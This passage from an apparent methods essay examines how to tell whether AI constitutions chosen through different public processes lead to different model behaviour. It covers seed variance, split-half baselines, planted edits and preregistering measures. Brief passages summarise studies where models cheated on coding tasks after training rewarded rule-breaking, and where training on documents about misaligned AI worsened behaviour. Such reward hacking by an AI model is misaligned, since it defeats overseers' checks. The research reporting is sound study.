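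In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers measured the agreement in a similar case. About 1,000 people rated and wrote criteria for good responses to particular prompts. The full lists had about 15 criteria per prompt, and the researchers condensed each into a core list of at most four compatible criteria. When they used the criteria to rank new responses, the full lists matched the crowd's order for 75% of pairs and the core lists for 76%. Given these figures, the two versions could have agreed with each other on anywhere from 51% to 99% of pairs, and they agreed on about 90%.

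That is far above the 63% expected if the errors were unrelated, which is unsurprising because the core lists came from the full ones. Principles from two different menus have no such connection, so a researcher can't assume their errors will overlap as much. The researcher already needs both series of decisions to calculate the two accuracies, so they can count the matches directly.

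## Training a model on each principle set

In Constitutional AI, the executor's decisions are training data, and the finished chatbot writes its own responses without seeing the principles. A researcher can test how the principles affect the finished chatbot's behaviour by training one model on each principle set and comparing the two models' responses. This comes closer to measuring differences users would notice than comparing the texts or an executor's choices does.

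A trained model's behavior depends on the principles, but also on the base model, the other training data, the strength of the training, and chance. Suppose a researcher trains a model on each set in the running example, but none of the training prompts is about medicine. Rules h and j then never affect the choice between two responses. Both models will probably answer a question about a rash much as the base model did, so they would look alike even though the rules are opposites.

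### The public and developer-written constitutions

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang and colleagues trained one model on the 75 public principles and another on the 58 developer-written ones. The two sets overlap by roughly half. The models differed only in their constitutions and had the same pre-training data, human feedback on helpfulness, training prompts, settings, number of training steps and random seeds.

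| Test | Public constitution | Developer-written constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo points) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

For the last two rows, paid raters talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Elo scores convert these choices into ratings. A model with a 22-point lead wins about 53% of comparisons. The researchers call this difference "only just statistically significant". Its standard error, roughly calculated from the number of comparisons, is about 13 points, so the difference would narrowly fail a two-sided test at the usual 5% level.

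The paper is also inconsistent about what the 22 points measure. Its table labels the row "Harmfulness", but the text refers to harmlessness and then concludes that people found the developer-written model slightly more helpful. Harmlessness is the most likely reading, since the raters were choosing the response they preferred, and it would make the developer-written model slightly more harmless. If the table's label were right, that model would be the more harmful of the two.

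The models differed more on BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out the information needed to answer it. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public principle on accessibility.

On OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with those of Americans in opinion surveys, the public model scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every political group. Huang and colleagues think the public's principles on impartiality made it decline to give opinions more often, and refusals don't resemble survey answers. If so, following principles chosen by Americans made the model less representative of Americans' opinions.

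Two of the researchers also read both constitutions and wrote prompts meant to elicit different responses. The public model declined to write a very scary story about death, in line with a principle that favours the least scary response, while the other model wrote one. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it wasn't, and the other replied that it had no view. When asked about legalising murder, the public model argued against it, and the other refused to discuss it.

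At least one of these examples is less clear. The researchers asked each model whether it agreed with a public principle against giving information without high confidence in it. The public model replied that accuracy should be a high priority, but added that withholding or qualifying information because of low confidence "could limit transparency". The researchers counted this reply as agreement, although its second half is an objection to the principle.

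Both models were trained on the same harmful prompts, and Huang and colleagues say that prompts tailored to the public principles might have worked better. Principles on creativity or accessibility were probably seldom relevant to choosing between two responses to a harmful request, so the experiment may understate how much the constitutions could change a model. The comparison also dates from 2023, and Beltoft and colleagues note that Anthropic trains its current models on a newer constitution.

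### A constitution about harm and one about clear answers

In January 2026, Bell and colleagues reported a similar experiment with the two constitutions from their surveys. One covers harm and bias, and the other is almost entirely about giving clear answers.

They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on each principle set. First, a language model answered 2,000 prompts, criticised each answer against a randomly chosen principle, and revised it. Mistral-7B was trained on the revised answers. Mistral-7B then produced pairs of responses to about 4,000 more prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini chose the response in each pair that better fitted a random principle. They used those choices in the final stage of training.

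The researchers tested the two models on MMLU and BBQ. They then read the models' responses to 100 red-teaming prompts, which are written to provoke unsafe behaviour, and recorded the themes in each response.

| Measure | Constitution that covers harm | Constitution about clear answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 62.4% | 62.1% |
| BBQ accuracy | 42.3% | 42.7% |
| BBQ bias score on ambiguous questions | 0.063 | 0.061 |
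| Reduces harm or redirects the user | 75% | 37% |
| Offers harmless resources or advice | 66% | 39% |
| Raises ethical considerations | 42% | 16% |
| Points out risks or consequences | 27% | 22% |
| Makes harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |

The models are nearly identical on the first three measures, but one made harmful suggestions more than three times as often as the other. With 100 prompts each, differences of 26 and 38 percentage points are far too large to come from the choice of prompts alone, though the five-point difference in pointing out risks easily could.

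Like the accuracies of two rules, these totals only set bounds on how often the models could have agreed on the same prompt. Harm reduction appeared in 75 responses from one model and 37 from the other, so the models could have matched on its presence or absence for as few as 12 prompts or as many as 62. Some pairs of responses were identical. For example, both models gave the same reply when asked for a fake story to ruin Scarlett Johansson's reputation.

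The figures also depend on the people who coded the responses. Two or more researchers coded a sample of 32 and resolved their disagreements, and individual researchers coded the remaining 168. Bell and colleagues do not say whether the coders knew which model had produced each response. A coder who expects one model to be safer may judge its borderline responses more generously.

Some responses were borderline. Asked for a fake news article about Samsung, the model with the constitution about clear answers described a rumour about a waterproof phone, called it false and advised readers to check such stories. The researchers coded this response as both misinformation and a harmful suggestion, but others might disagree. The researchers' expectations alone seem unlikely to explain the 38-point gap, but they could account for part of it.

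A researcher could easily hide the source of each response by removing the labels and shuffling the responses, then have two people code them all. In a similar test in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), two language models rated four unlabeled constitutions, and both models' ratings matched the ethical theory behind each one.

Two other features of the experiment affect how far the result applies. The training and test prompts came from the same red-teaming dataset, so the test covered the kind of request that training had concentrated on. The prompt for revising answers also included an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, whichever constitution the model was applying. Some of the caution in both models therefore came from that instruction, and the gap between them might have been wider without it.

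### Why benchmarks find so little difference

MMLU and GSM8K questions have fixed correct answers. The answer to an anatomy question doesn't depend on whether an AI should give medical advice, and both models in each experiment learned anatomy from the same pre-training data. Equal scores are useful evidence that neither constitution damaged the model's abilities. But two opposite constitutions would probably produce equal scores too, so the scores are almost no help in judging whether the constitutions agree.

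In a more recent experiment, behaviour changed a lot while such scores barely changed. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on three constitutions. Each contained the same five rules, including a preference for American companies and one for six particular cheeses. The researchers chose these two preferences because the original model had neither. After training, the models almost always picked the American company and the listed cheese, which the original model rarely did. Their scores on tests of scientific knowledge and instruction following were close to the original's.

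If two models trained on different principle sets behave alike, the principles may be equivalent in practice, or the training may have been too weak to have any effect. To check which is more likely, a researcher can add the same arbitrary preference to both sets, such as a rule about cheese. If neither model picks up the preference, their similarity is no evidence that the sets agree.

The three constitutions in this experiment differed in how they justified the rules. The first gave no reasons, the second said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived four of the rules from the fifth, loyalty to America. When the researchers asked the models to explain their choices, the second model's answers cited its constitution and the third's cited benefits to America. The models' behaviour differed little, even after further training that rewarded breaking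 the rules. At least for this model and these rules, two constitutions can therefore produce similar behaviour even when much of their text differs and the model explains its motives differently.

Tests of values can be insensitive too, if most models already score near the maximum. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on medical dilemmas under four conditions: no constitution, principles from the American Medical Association, guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO), and a short instruction to do no harm. It put each constitution in the prompt instead of training the models on it. Other models scored the answers from 0 to 2 on four ethical principles. Beneficence, or acting for the patient's good, averaged 1.89 without a constitution and barely changed with one. Scores for autonomy and justice started lower and changed the most. The WHO guidance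 raised Yi-1.5-34B's justice score from 1.36 to 1.70, but its beneficence score only from 1.92 to 1.95.

Even a test written from the constitution itself may not show whether a model learned from it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used multiple-choice questions whose answers follow from a particular constitution. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B answered 94.2% of a sample correctly without seeing that constitution, and 98.3% with it in the prompt. A capable model would apparently choose most of the answers anyway. A score of 95% after training would be weak evidence that the model had learned the constitution, because a model that had never seen it could do about as well.

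### Why hand-picked prompts find so much

The prompts in *Collective Constitutional AI* came from people who had read both constitutions and were looking for differences. The published examples were selected again, as they are all pairs of responses that did differ. They are good evidence that the models can behave differently, and often in the direction the principles would suggest. Because of how they were selected, they don't show how common such differences are.

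The red-teaming prompts in the Mistral experiment are less selective, because the dataset existed before either constitution. But they all concern harm, which only one of the constitutions covers. If red-teaming prompts made up 1% of a chatbot's conversations and the models behaved alike in the rest, the 26-point gap in harmful suggestions would shrink to about a quarter of a point across all conversations. Even a gap that small could matter, since one dangerous answer may do more damage than many dull ones.

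Some prompts about the principles can still miss a large difference. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models to choose ships for trading runs. Some models first read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. The models then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time.

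The researchers then repeated the second stage with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones that favoured profit over the charter. This model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet in conversation the two models showed similar knowledge of its clauses and endorsed it at similar rates. Asking a model whether it agrees with a principle, as Huang and colleagues did with some of their prompts, is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it follows the principle when doing so means giving something up.

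### The base model and the rest of the training

The charter experiment also shows how strongly other training data can affect the comparison. The documents about the charter came to 190 million tokens (words or parts of words), but 164 examples outweighed them. The model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to very small models. If the organisers of two public processes use slightly different examples for the rest of the training, those examples could matter more than the menus.

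The training method can also change how large an effect the same pair of texts seems to have. Using another model, Gemma-4-26B, Baines and colleagues compared supervised training, in which a model imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards for good ones. After supervised training, reading about the charter changed how often the model followed it by 34%. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8%.

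OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar loss. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned AI. If models trained on opposite messages get similar scores after full training, similar scores for two constitutions don't show that the constitutions are alike.

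The effect of a constitution also depends on the base model. On the medical dilemmas of Yang and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B had almost the same overall score with the medical association's principles as with the WHO guidance (1.75 against 1.76). MiMo-7B-RL scored higher with the WHO guidance (1.71 against 1.54), and Llama-3-8B scored much lower with it (1.25 against 1.67). A researcher who tested only Gemma-3-27B would call the two constitutions equivalent. These are fairly small open models, and current leading ones may respond more uniformly, but that needs testing.

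The obvious remedy is to train several base models on each constitution. *Open Character Training* (2025) did this with 11 hand-written constitutions and three open models. Training three base models on each of two constitutions takes six runs, not counting repeats.

### What one training run cannot show

Training the same model twice on the same constitution will give somewhat different results. As *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) explains, the random seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any parameters added during training. This variation is the repeat-run baseline for trained models, and neither of the two experiments on different constitutions measured it.

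The amount of variation between seeds depends on the test. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) trained models with five seeds each on standard language tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 3.6 percentage points on COPA, which tests reasoning about causes and effects, but under 0.3 on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the harmfulness score of a small Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds, with otherwise identical training. A gap of that size between models trained on two constitutions could therefore come from the seed rather than the constitutions.

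Larger models have the problem too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in the study. The language the model reasoned in did not vary, but the share of responses that never gave an answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. That range is as wide as the gap in harm reduction between the two Mistral models. The measures and models are too different to compare directly, but the size of a 38-point gap between two single runs clearly doesn't rule out chance.

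Seeds sometimes matter less than this. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) measured how much one training contrast changed how readily a model stops after being told it is wrong. The effect was between 11.1 and 12.5 points across three seeds of a Llama 3.1 model, but only 1.9 points with Qwen3-8B as the base model.

If σ is the standard deviation between repeats, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. With σ = 4.4, that is 6.2 points, so two models trained on the *same* constitution would differ by more than 12 points about one time in 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ at the usual 5% level, a researcher needs roughly

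runs per constitution = 16 × (σ/Δ)².

This gives 13 runs for a difference of 5 points and 4 for a difference of 10. More test questions cannot replace these runs. They would reduce the standard error of 0.38 points that Bell and colleagues report for MMLU, but that error doesn't include the variation from training.

Huang and colleagues used the same seeds for both models, which removes some accidental differences, such as a different order of prompts, but doesn't show whether the result would hold with other seeds. The public model had lower bias on all nine dimensions of BBQ. These nine scores come from the same pair of models, so they are not independent, and one chance difference in training could have lowered them all. The result is therefore weaker evidence than nine independent comparisons, which would all favor the public model only once in 512 times if each were equally likely to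 favor either model.

The same limit applies to findings of no difference. Khursheed and colleagues point out that they trained only one model on each constitution, so chance could also have hidden a real effect of the reasons behind the rules. They did repeat the later training that rewarded breaking the rules. The rate of cheating on coding tasks differed no more between the two models they compared than between repeats of that training. This is better evidence that two constitutions have similar effects than a single pair of scores would be, though the repeats cover only the last stage of training.

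Few researchers can afford 13 training runs per constitution, but even one repeat with a new seed is useful. If two models trained on the same constitution differ about as much as models trained on different ones, the experiment gives no reason to attribute the difference to the constitutions. If models trained on the same constitution differ much less, that is some evidence that the constitutions matter, but it isn't conclusive, because a few repeats estimate the noise poorly. For example, the three runs in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

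## Telling real instability from an effect of the measure

The invented example now has nine scores, from 0 to 1.00, for the same two outcomes. The votes and principles did not change from one score to the next, so the spread comes entirely from the choice of measure.

| Measure | Score | Difference it reflects | Difference it misses | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index on the six shared statements | 1.00 | changes in which of these the public selects | everything about g, h, i and j | false stability |
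| Spearman's rho | 0.89 | the two swaps in order | everything about g, h, i and j | false stability |
| Kendall's tau | 0.73 | the two swaps in order | everything about g, h, i and j, and how small the changes in support were | either |
| Exact overlap (Jaccard) | 0.43 | the four unshared statements | that g and i agree | false instability |
| Overlap matched by hand (Jaccard) | 0.67 | that h and j don't match | that h and j conflict | false stability |
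| Overlap matched by subject (Jaccard) | 1.00 | missing subjects | that h and j conflict | false stability |
| Agreement on 1,000 ordinary prompts | 0.98 | how rarely decisions differ | that the differences all concern medicine | false stability |
| Cohen's kappa on the same prompts | 0.49 | agreement beyond chance | how rarely decisions differ | false instability |
| Agreement on the medical prompts | 0 | opposite decisions on medical advice | agreement on everything else | false instability |

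### False stability and false instability

A measure shows false stability when it gives a high score to outcomes that differ in a way that matters, and false instability when it gives a low score to outcomes that don't. Both depend on a judgement about what matters. Someone who asks a chatbot only for recipes can rely on the 0.98, but it would mislead someone who asks about a rash.

In the example, some scores can make the principles look more stable than they are, because they leave out the statements that differ, don't detect a contradiction, or dilute the disagreement about medicine with prompts on other subjects. Other scores can exaggerate instability because they change sharply when the difference is small, such as a reworded principle or different decisions on 20 of the 1,000 prompts. Tau can have both problems at once.

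Averages hide changes in other fields too. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) describes how adding irrelevant text to questions can flip a language model's individual answers in ways its overall accuracy doesn't show.

### Comparing halves of the same run

A score of 0.43 is hard to judge without knowing how similar two runs would be if the menu had stayed the same. This repeat-run baseline would ideally come from running the whole process twice. A researcher can approximate it with the votes from a single run:

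1. Randomly split the people who voted on menu 1 into two halves.
2. Treat each half as a separate run. Calculate the support for each statement, select the principles and, for a measure of behaviour, have the executor decide the cases.
3. Score the similarity of the two outcomes.
4. Repeat this with new random splits, perhaps 1,000 times, and record the average and the range.
5. Do the same for menu 2.
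6. Compare halves from menu 1 with halves from menu 2, so that every outcome comes from the same number of people.

Suppose the exact overlap between halves from different menus averages 0.43. If two halves from the same menu share three of their five principles in 70% of splits and four in the other 30%, their overlap averages 0.50. Changing the menu then lowers the score by only 0.07, and most of the apparent instability is ordinary variation between groups of voters. But if halves from the same menu share all five principles in 70% of splits and four in the rest, their overlap averages 0.90. None of these splits would score as low as 0.43, so the menu clearly makes a large difference.

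Ordinary variation can be large. *The Review Lottery* (2026) studied peer review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. For each of 18,740 papers, it compared the decisions that two random pairs of the paper's reviewers would have produced. The two decisions differed for about 30% of papers. If the conference introduced a new review form and 30% of decisions changed, that alone would be no reason to think the form caused the changes.

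The baseline can also differ greatly between measures computed from the same answers. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split the respondents to a survey in half 1,000 times. The two halves' rankings of the questions by average answer correlated at 0.98, but their rankings by a measure of ideological difference correlated at only 0.35. One language model's predictions of the second ranking correlated with a half-sample at 0.47, higher than the correlation between the two halves, because the predictions contained no sampling noise of their own.

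Each row of the table therefore needs its own baseline. For the rows on behaviour, the baseline should include the executor's inconsistency, since the models that Clifford and colleagues tested were consistent with themselves only about 81% of the time.

Halves contain fewer votes than full runs, so they differ more by chance. For correlations, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the result for full-sized runs:

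corrected correlation = 2r ÷ (1 + r),

where r is the correlation between halves. A correlation of 0.60 between halves becomes 0.75. *The Illusion of Robustness* also gives a formula that relates the observed correlation between two noisy sets of results to the true one. Rearranged, it is

true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability 1 × reliability 2),

where each reliability is the corrected correlation between halves. If support for the shared statements correlates at 0.72 between the menus, and each menu has a reliability of 0.80, the estimated true correlation is 0.90. These formulas don't apply to overlap scores such as the Jaccard index, which is why the procedure above compares halves only with other halves.

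How the researcher splits the participants matters too. In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026), participants rated different sets of images, so the researchers split the participants within each set, 10,000 times. Early voters on Polis miss later statements, so a researcher could similarly split each day's participants separately to avoid putting most of the early voters in one half.

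### Testing the gap

A permutation test can check whether the gap between the within-menu and between-menu scores could be due to chance. The researcher divides each menu's voters once into separate groups, say four per menu, and works out an outcome for each of the eight groups. The gap is the average similarity of groups with the same menu minus the average similarity of groups with different menus. The 1,000 random splits can't be used for this test because they reuse the same people, so their results aren't independent.

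The researcher then reassigns the menu labels among the eight groups in every possible way and recalculates the gap each time. If the menu has no effect, the true labels are no more likely than any others to produce a large gap. There are 35 ways to divide eight groups into two sets of four, so if the true division gives the largest gap, the p-value is 1/35, or about 0.03. With three groups per menu there are only ten divisions, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10. The test also requires the organisers to assign people to menus at random. Otherwise, differences between the voters could cause the gap.

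For exact overlap, this test mostly confirms the obvious, since g can't appear in the outcome of a menu that lacks it, so the size of the gap is more informative than the p-value. The test is more useful for measures of meaning and behaviour, because the menu could plausibly have no effect on them.

### What a split of one run leaves out

Both halves of a run's participants voted on the same statements. If the organisers repeated the 2023 process with the same 21 seed statements, participants would submit different statements, and moderators might make different decisions. Splitting the 2023 votes leaves out this variation, so it probably overstates how similar repeat runs would be. To find out whether the seeds matter, a researcher needs at least two complete runs with the same seeds.

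When the same people vote again, they may remember their earlier answers. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, reduced a similar effect by bringing the same online juries back to decide similar cases, but changing the pseudonyms that members saw so that they didn't realise they had worked together before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion hardened the opinion that most members already held, so a consistent process isn't necessarily a good one. Combining members' views without discussion made the decisions less consistent, which may be relevant to Polis, where people vote without discussing the statements.

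### Opinion groups that the votes don't reproduce

It is especially hard to set a baseline for group-aware consensus, because it depends on opinion groups as well as votes. Gelauff's August 2026 study of 119 Polis conversations found that participants had no access to most of the statements people wrote. Only about 45% of the roughly 37,000 statements ever received a vote from anyone but their author. A few large conversations account for much of this, and in the typical conversation the figure was almost 90%.

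Earlier votes also affect which statements people see, because Polis normally uses them to decide which statements to show more often. If two statements have ten votes each and separate the groups equally well, one that everyone agreed with gets 121 times the priority of one that everyone rejected. Between March 2025 and July 2026, a software bug gave all statements equal priority. Two runs with the same menu, one during that period and one after it, would therefore have shown people different parts of the menu. Two halves of a single run share the same history, which is another reason their similarity may be too high a baseline.

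Gelauff also could not reproduce the opinion groups that Polis had exported. The software updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each update from the previous result. The final groups therefore depend on earlier ones, which the exported data do not include. Changing the random starting point left the groups identical in about 98% of cases, so the starting point does not explain the mismatch.

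Even the number of groups often changed. When Gelauff applied Polis's rules to the final votes without the intermediate steps, the number matched the reported one in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in nine. Gelauff claims only that the recalculated groups are different, not that they are more correct.

This leaves no clean way to split the participants. If both halves keep the exported groups, the halves are not independent, because Polis formed those groups from everyone's votes, and their scores will probably be too similar. If the researcher forms new groups in each half, the baseline comes from a different procedure than the published result. One half might also have three groups where the other has two, which would lower its scores even if support were the same. Replaying the votes in order would avoid both problems, but the exports don't record when Polis recalculated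 the groups or when moderators made decisions.

Gelauff recommends that organisers do their own analysis after voting closes. To compare menus, they could apply one documented grouping method to every full run and every half. The baseline would then be valid for that method, though not for the groups that Polis displayed. They could also report each statement's overall support, which doesn't depend on groups. If overall support is stable across halves but the group-based score isn't, the instability probably comes from the grouping rather than from public opinion.

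### Planting known changes

A baseline shows how much a measure varies by chance, but not whether it responds to the differences it is meant to detect. To test this, a researcher can edit a principle set in known ways and compare each edited copy with the original. If the measure is meant to capture agreement in meaning, rewording a principle should leave the score unchanged, and reversing a principle should lower it.

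Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, used this approach for measures that compare the internal representations of neural networks (the numbers a network computes for each input). A good measure should detect changes that affect what the network can do (sensitivity) and ignore those that don't (specificity). They counted a change as detectable only if it produced a larger distance than the one between two networks that differed only in their random seed.

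They then deleted components of a representation, starting with the least important. CKA, a popular measure, didn't pass the threshold until they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, accuracy on a test that used the representation had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%, so CKA had shown false stability. Another measure, PWCCA, passed its threshold after about 55%, but it had the opposite problem. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two networks with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

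The same test is easy to apply to the first principle set in the running example. Here, two principles count as a match in the hand comparison only if each follows from the other, and the executor gives medical advice unless a rule forbids it.

| Edit to the first set | Should the score fall? | Exact overlap | Matched by subject | Matched by hand | Agreement on medical prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
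| Put the principles in reverse order | no | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reword g as i | no | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Split c into a rule on racism and one on sexism | no | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Delete h, the ban on medical advice | yes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Replace h with its opposite, j | yes | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |

None of the four measures is adequate by itself. Splitting a principle changes nothing of substance, yet it lowers exact overlap more than deleting the rule on medical advice does. Matching by subject doesn't detect the reversal. Matching by hand fails only on the split, and the researcher can prevent that by first dividing both sets into single ideas. The medical prompts detect the deletion and the reversal but can't distinguish them, and they probably wouldn't detect the deletion of the privacy rule.

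The repeat-run baseline determines which of these changes a real comparison could detect. If two halves of one menu have an average exact overlap of 0.50, none of the edits in the table would lower the score below that, so a researcher relying on exact overlap would be unlikely to notice that one principle had reversed. The same reversal would be much easier to detect with a baseline of 0.90.

For small menus, a researcher can go beyond five edits and test every possible pair of outcomes. There are 56 ways to select five statements from eight, so two menus have 3,136 possible pairs of outcomes. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) did this for selections from seven features, some of them near-duplicates, which gave 16,384 pairs. Several measures scored the same pairs very differently, and the only measure without a correction for chance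 differed strongly from all the others.

For long constitutions, deliberately making changes of increasing size would make more sense. In *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures for neural networks, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) trained groups of five models, giving each group a larger share of random labels, from none to all. A measure should rate models within a group as more alike than models from different groups. A researcher could likewise reverse none, five or 15 of 75 principles, write several paraphrases of each version, and check whether a measure groups paraphrases of the same version together.

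The edits should include pairs that share most of their words but require opposite conduct. Frias examined the test suites of four software components that compare texts by their embeddings, and none contained such a pair. A component could therefore pass all its tests and still treat a rule and its reversal as the same. Deleting a condition from a principle is also a useful edit, because the working check that Frias audited ranked such deletions no better than chance.

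A measure can be stable and still capture the wrong thing. Li and colleagues used embeddings to measure gratitude in short texts. Eight reasonable versions of the measure agreed with a reliability of 0.85 out of 1, but the topic of the texts alone explained 78% of the variation in the gratitude score. They also reviewed 17 influential papers that propose computational measures of social concepts. Eleven fully documented the reliability of their measure, but none fully showed that the measure captured more than features such as topic or style.

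Organisers can also include reworded statements on the menu. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests asking people about pairs such as "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", which it treats as equivalent, to see whether they receive the same support. In the running example, half of the voters given one menu could see g and the other half could see i. If g had ten points more support, part of the difference between the menus would come from wording. A measure that compared endorsement rates would correctly register this wording effect, even though the two statements mean the same thing.

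### Choosing the measure after the results

Anyone who calculates all nine scores can pick a convenient one afterwards. For example, an organiser could truthfully report a score of 1.00 because the public selected the same shared statements in both runs, while a critic could just as truthfully report a score of 0 because the executor never made the same decision about medical advice.

Researchers can choose a poor measure without meaning to mislead. In *Pattern-Based Graph Classification*, Potin, Figueiredo and colleagues (2025) compared 38 measures for judging which patterns distinguish two kinds of network. They describe the choice between such measures as largely ad hoc, and found that some popular ones were not associated with the best results. Klabunde and colleagues note that researchers often propose a new similarity measure together with new criteria for what makes a measure good,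 and ignore the earlier criteria. A new measure can then look like an improvement because the people who proposed it also chose the criteria for judging it.

The remedy is to specify the measure before seeing the results. "We will measure overlap" is too vague, because changing only the rule for matching principles can move the score from 0.43 to 1.00. The plan should also specify how the organisers will select the principles, which cases and executor they will use, how they will calculate the baseline, and how large a gap they will treat as important. They should run the planted-change tests before settling the plan. Otherwise they might commit to matching by subject and, in good faith, report a misleading 1.00.

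Frias shows why such commitments are useful. In an early headline result, reversing an instruction moved its embedding less than rewording it did in all 180 cases. A review by AI agents, with scoring rules set in advance, traced this to differences in word overlap. With overlap held equal, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Frias had also set a pass mark of 0.70 for the rule combining the cosine with word overlap, and predicted it would pass, so its accuracy of 0.53 on separate texts counted as a failure.

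Researchers can still explore other measures later, as long as they say so. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, for example, states that its split-half analysis was not part of the registered plan.

The plan should also account for the number of tests. If the menu had no effect, nine independent tests at the 5% level would have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Tests on the same votes are not independent, so the chance would probably be lower. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) registered their hypotheses in advance and corrected for multiple testing across nine closely related tests of participants' satisfaction.

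### Several numbers and no verdict

Reporting several measures makes it harder to hide an unfavourable result, but it may leave readers without a clear conclusion. A list of scores between 0 and 1 is little help to an organiser who has to decide whether to publish a constitution or run the process again.

Averaging the scores doesn't help. The nine scores in the example average 0.69, which doesn't describe anything about the two outcomes. Adding another rank correlation would probably raise the average, and adding prompts about a second disputed subject would lower it.

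Each measure assesses something different, so two scores that seem to conflict are often compatible. The 1.00 on shared statements and the 0 on medical prompts are both correct. People made the same choices when they had the same options, and a rule that was on only one menu reversed what the chatbot does. The organiser needs both scores to see that the two rules on medical advice should be on the same menu next time. Li and colleagues say more generally that the validity of a measurement is an argument from several kinds of evidence, not a single statistic.

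This doesn't fully answer the objection. If the texts are very similar but the behaviour isn't, someone still has to judge which matters more, because this isn't a statistical question. The organiser can decide before seeing the results, by naming one main measure that suits the purpose and treating the others as checks. If the purpose is to protect people who ask for medical advice, agreement on medical prompts should be the main measure, even though it leaves out 98% of the conversations.

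### An experiment nobody has published

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have rerun a public process on AI principles with alternative menus and scored the results by several measures. The closest study, by Anthis and colleagues from Google DeepMind, simulated 5,947 deliberations in which AI agents representing simulated people divided a budget among four priorities for AI policy. The researchers randomly varied six inputs, including the length of the agents' messages and their speaking order.

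In the experiment, the similarity between the group's budget and each simulated person's preferred budget was 100 minus half the sum of the absolute differences. If a person prefers a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chooses 30, 30, 20 and 20, the similarity is 90. People had more influence if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later, so parts of the procedure that had nothing to do with what people wanted affected the outcome. But the four priorities were fixed for each topic, so the experiment didn't test the effect of offering different ones, and it used only one measure of similarity.

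An earlier stage of the same project shows that a measure can easily miss differences. In 1,000 deliberations, agents wrote policies in ordinary language. The simulated people were readily satisfied with them, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Almost any two of these policies would have looked equally acceptable if measured by satisfaction, so the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another.

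Beltoft and colleagues also used simulations to test their procedure for revising a constitution. They varied the share of participants who acted in bad faith, not the statements people could choose from.

An experiment with real people seems feasible. An organiser could randomly assign 2,000 participants to two menus and divide each menu's voters into four groups of 250, enough for the permutation test described above. If people cast about 34 votes each, as they did in 2023, each group would produce 8,500 votes. A menu of 275 statements would average about 31 votes per statement in each group, compared with 139 in the original process. A fixed menu of 60 statements would average about 142. Fixing the menu would also ensure that groups with the same menu vote on the same statements, although the experiment then couldn't show how the opening statements influence what participants submit.
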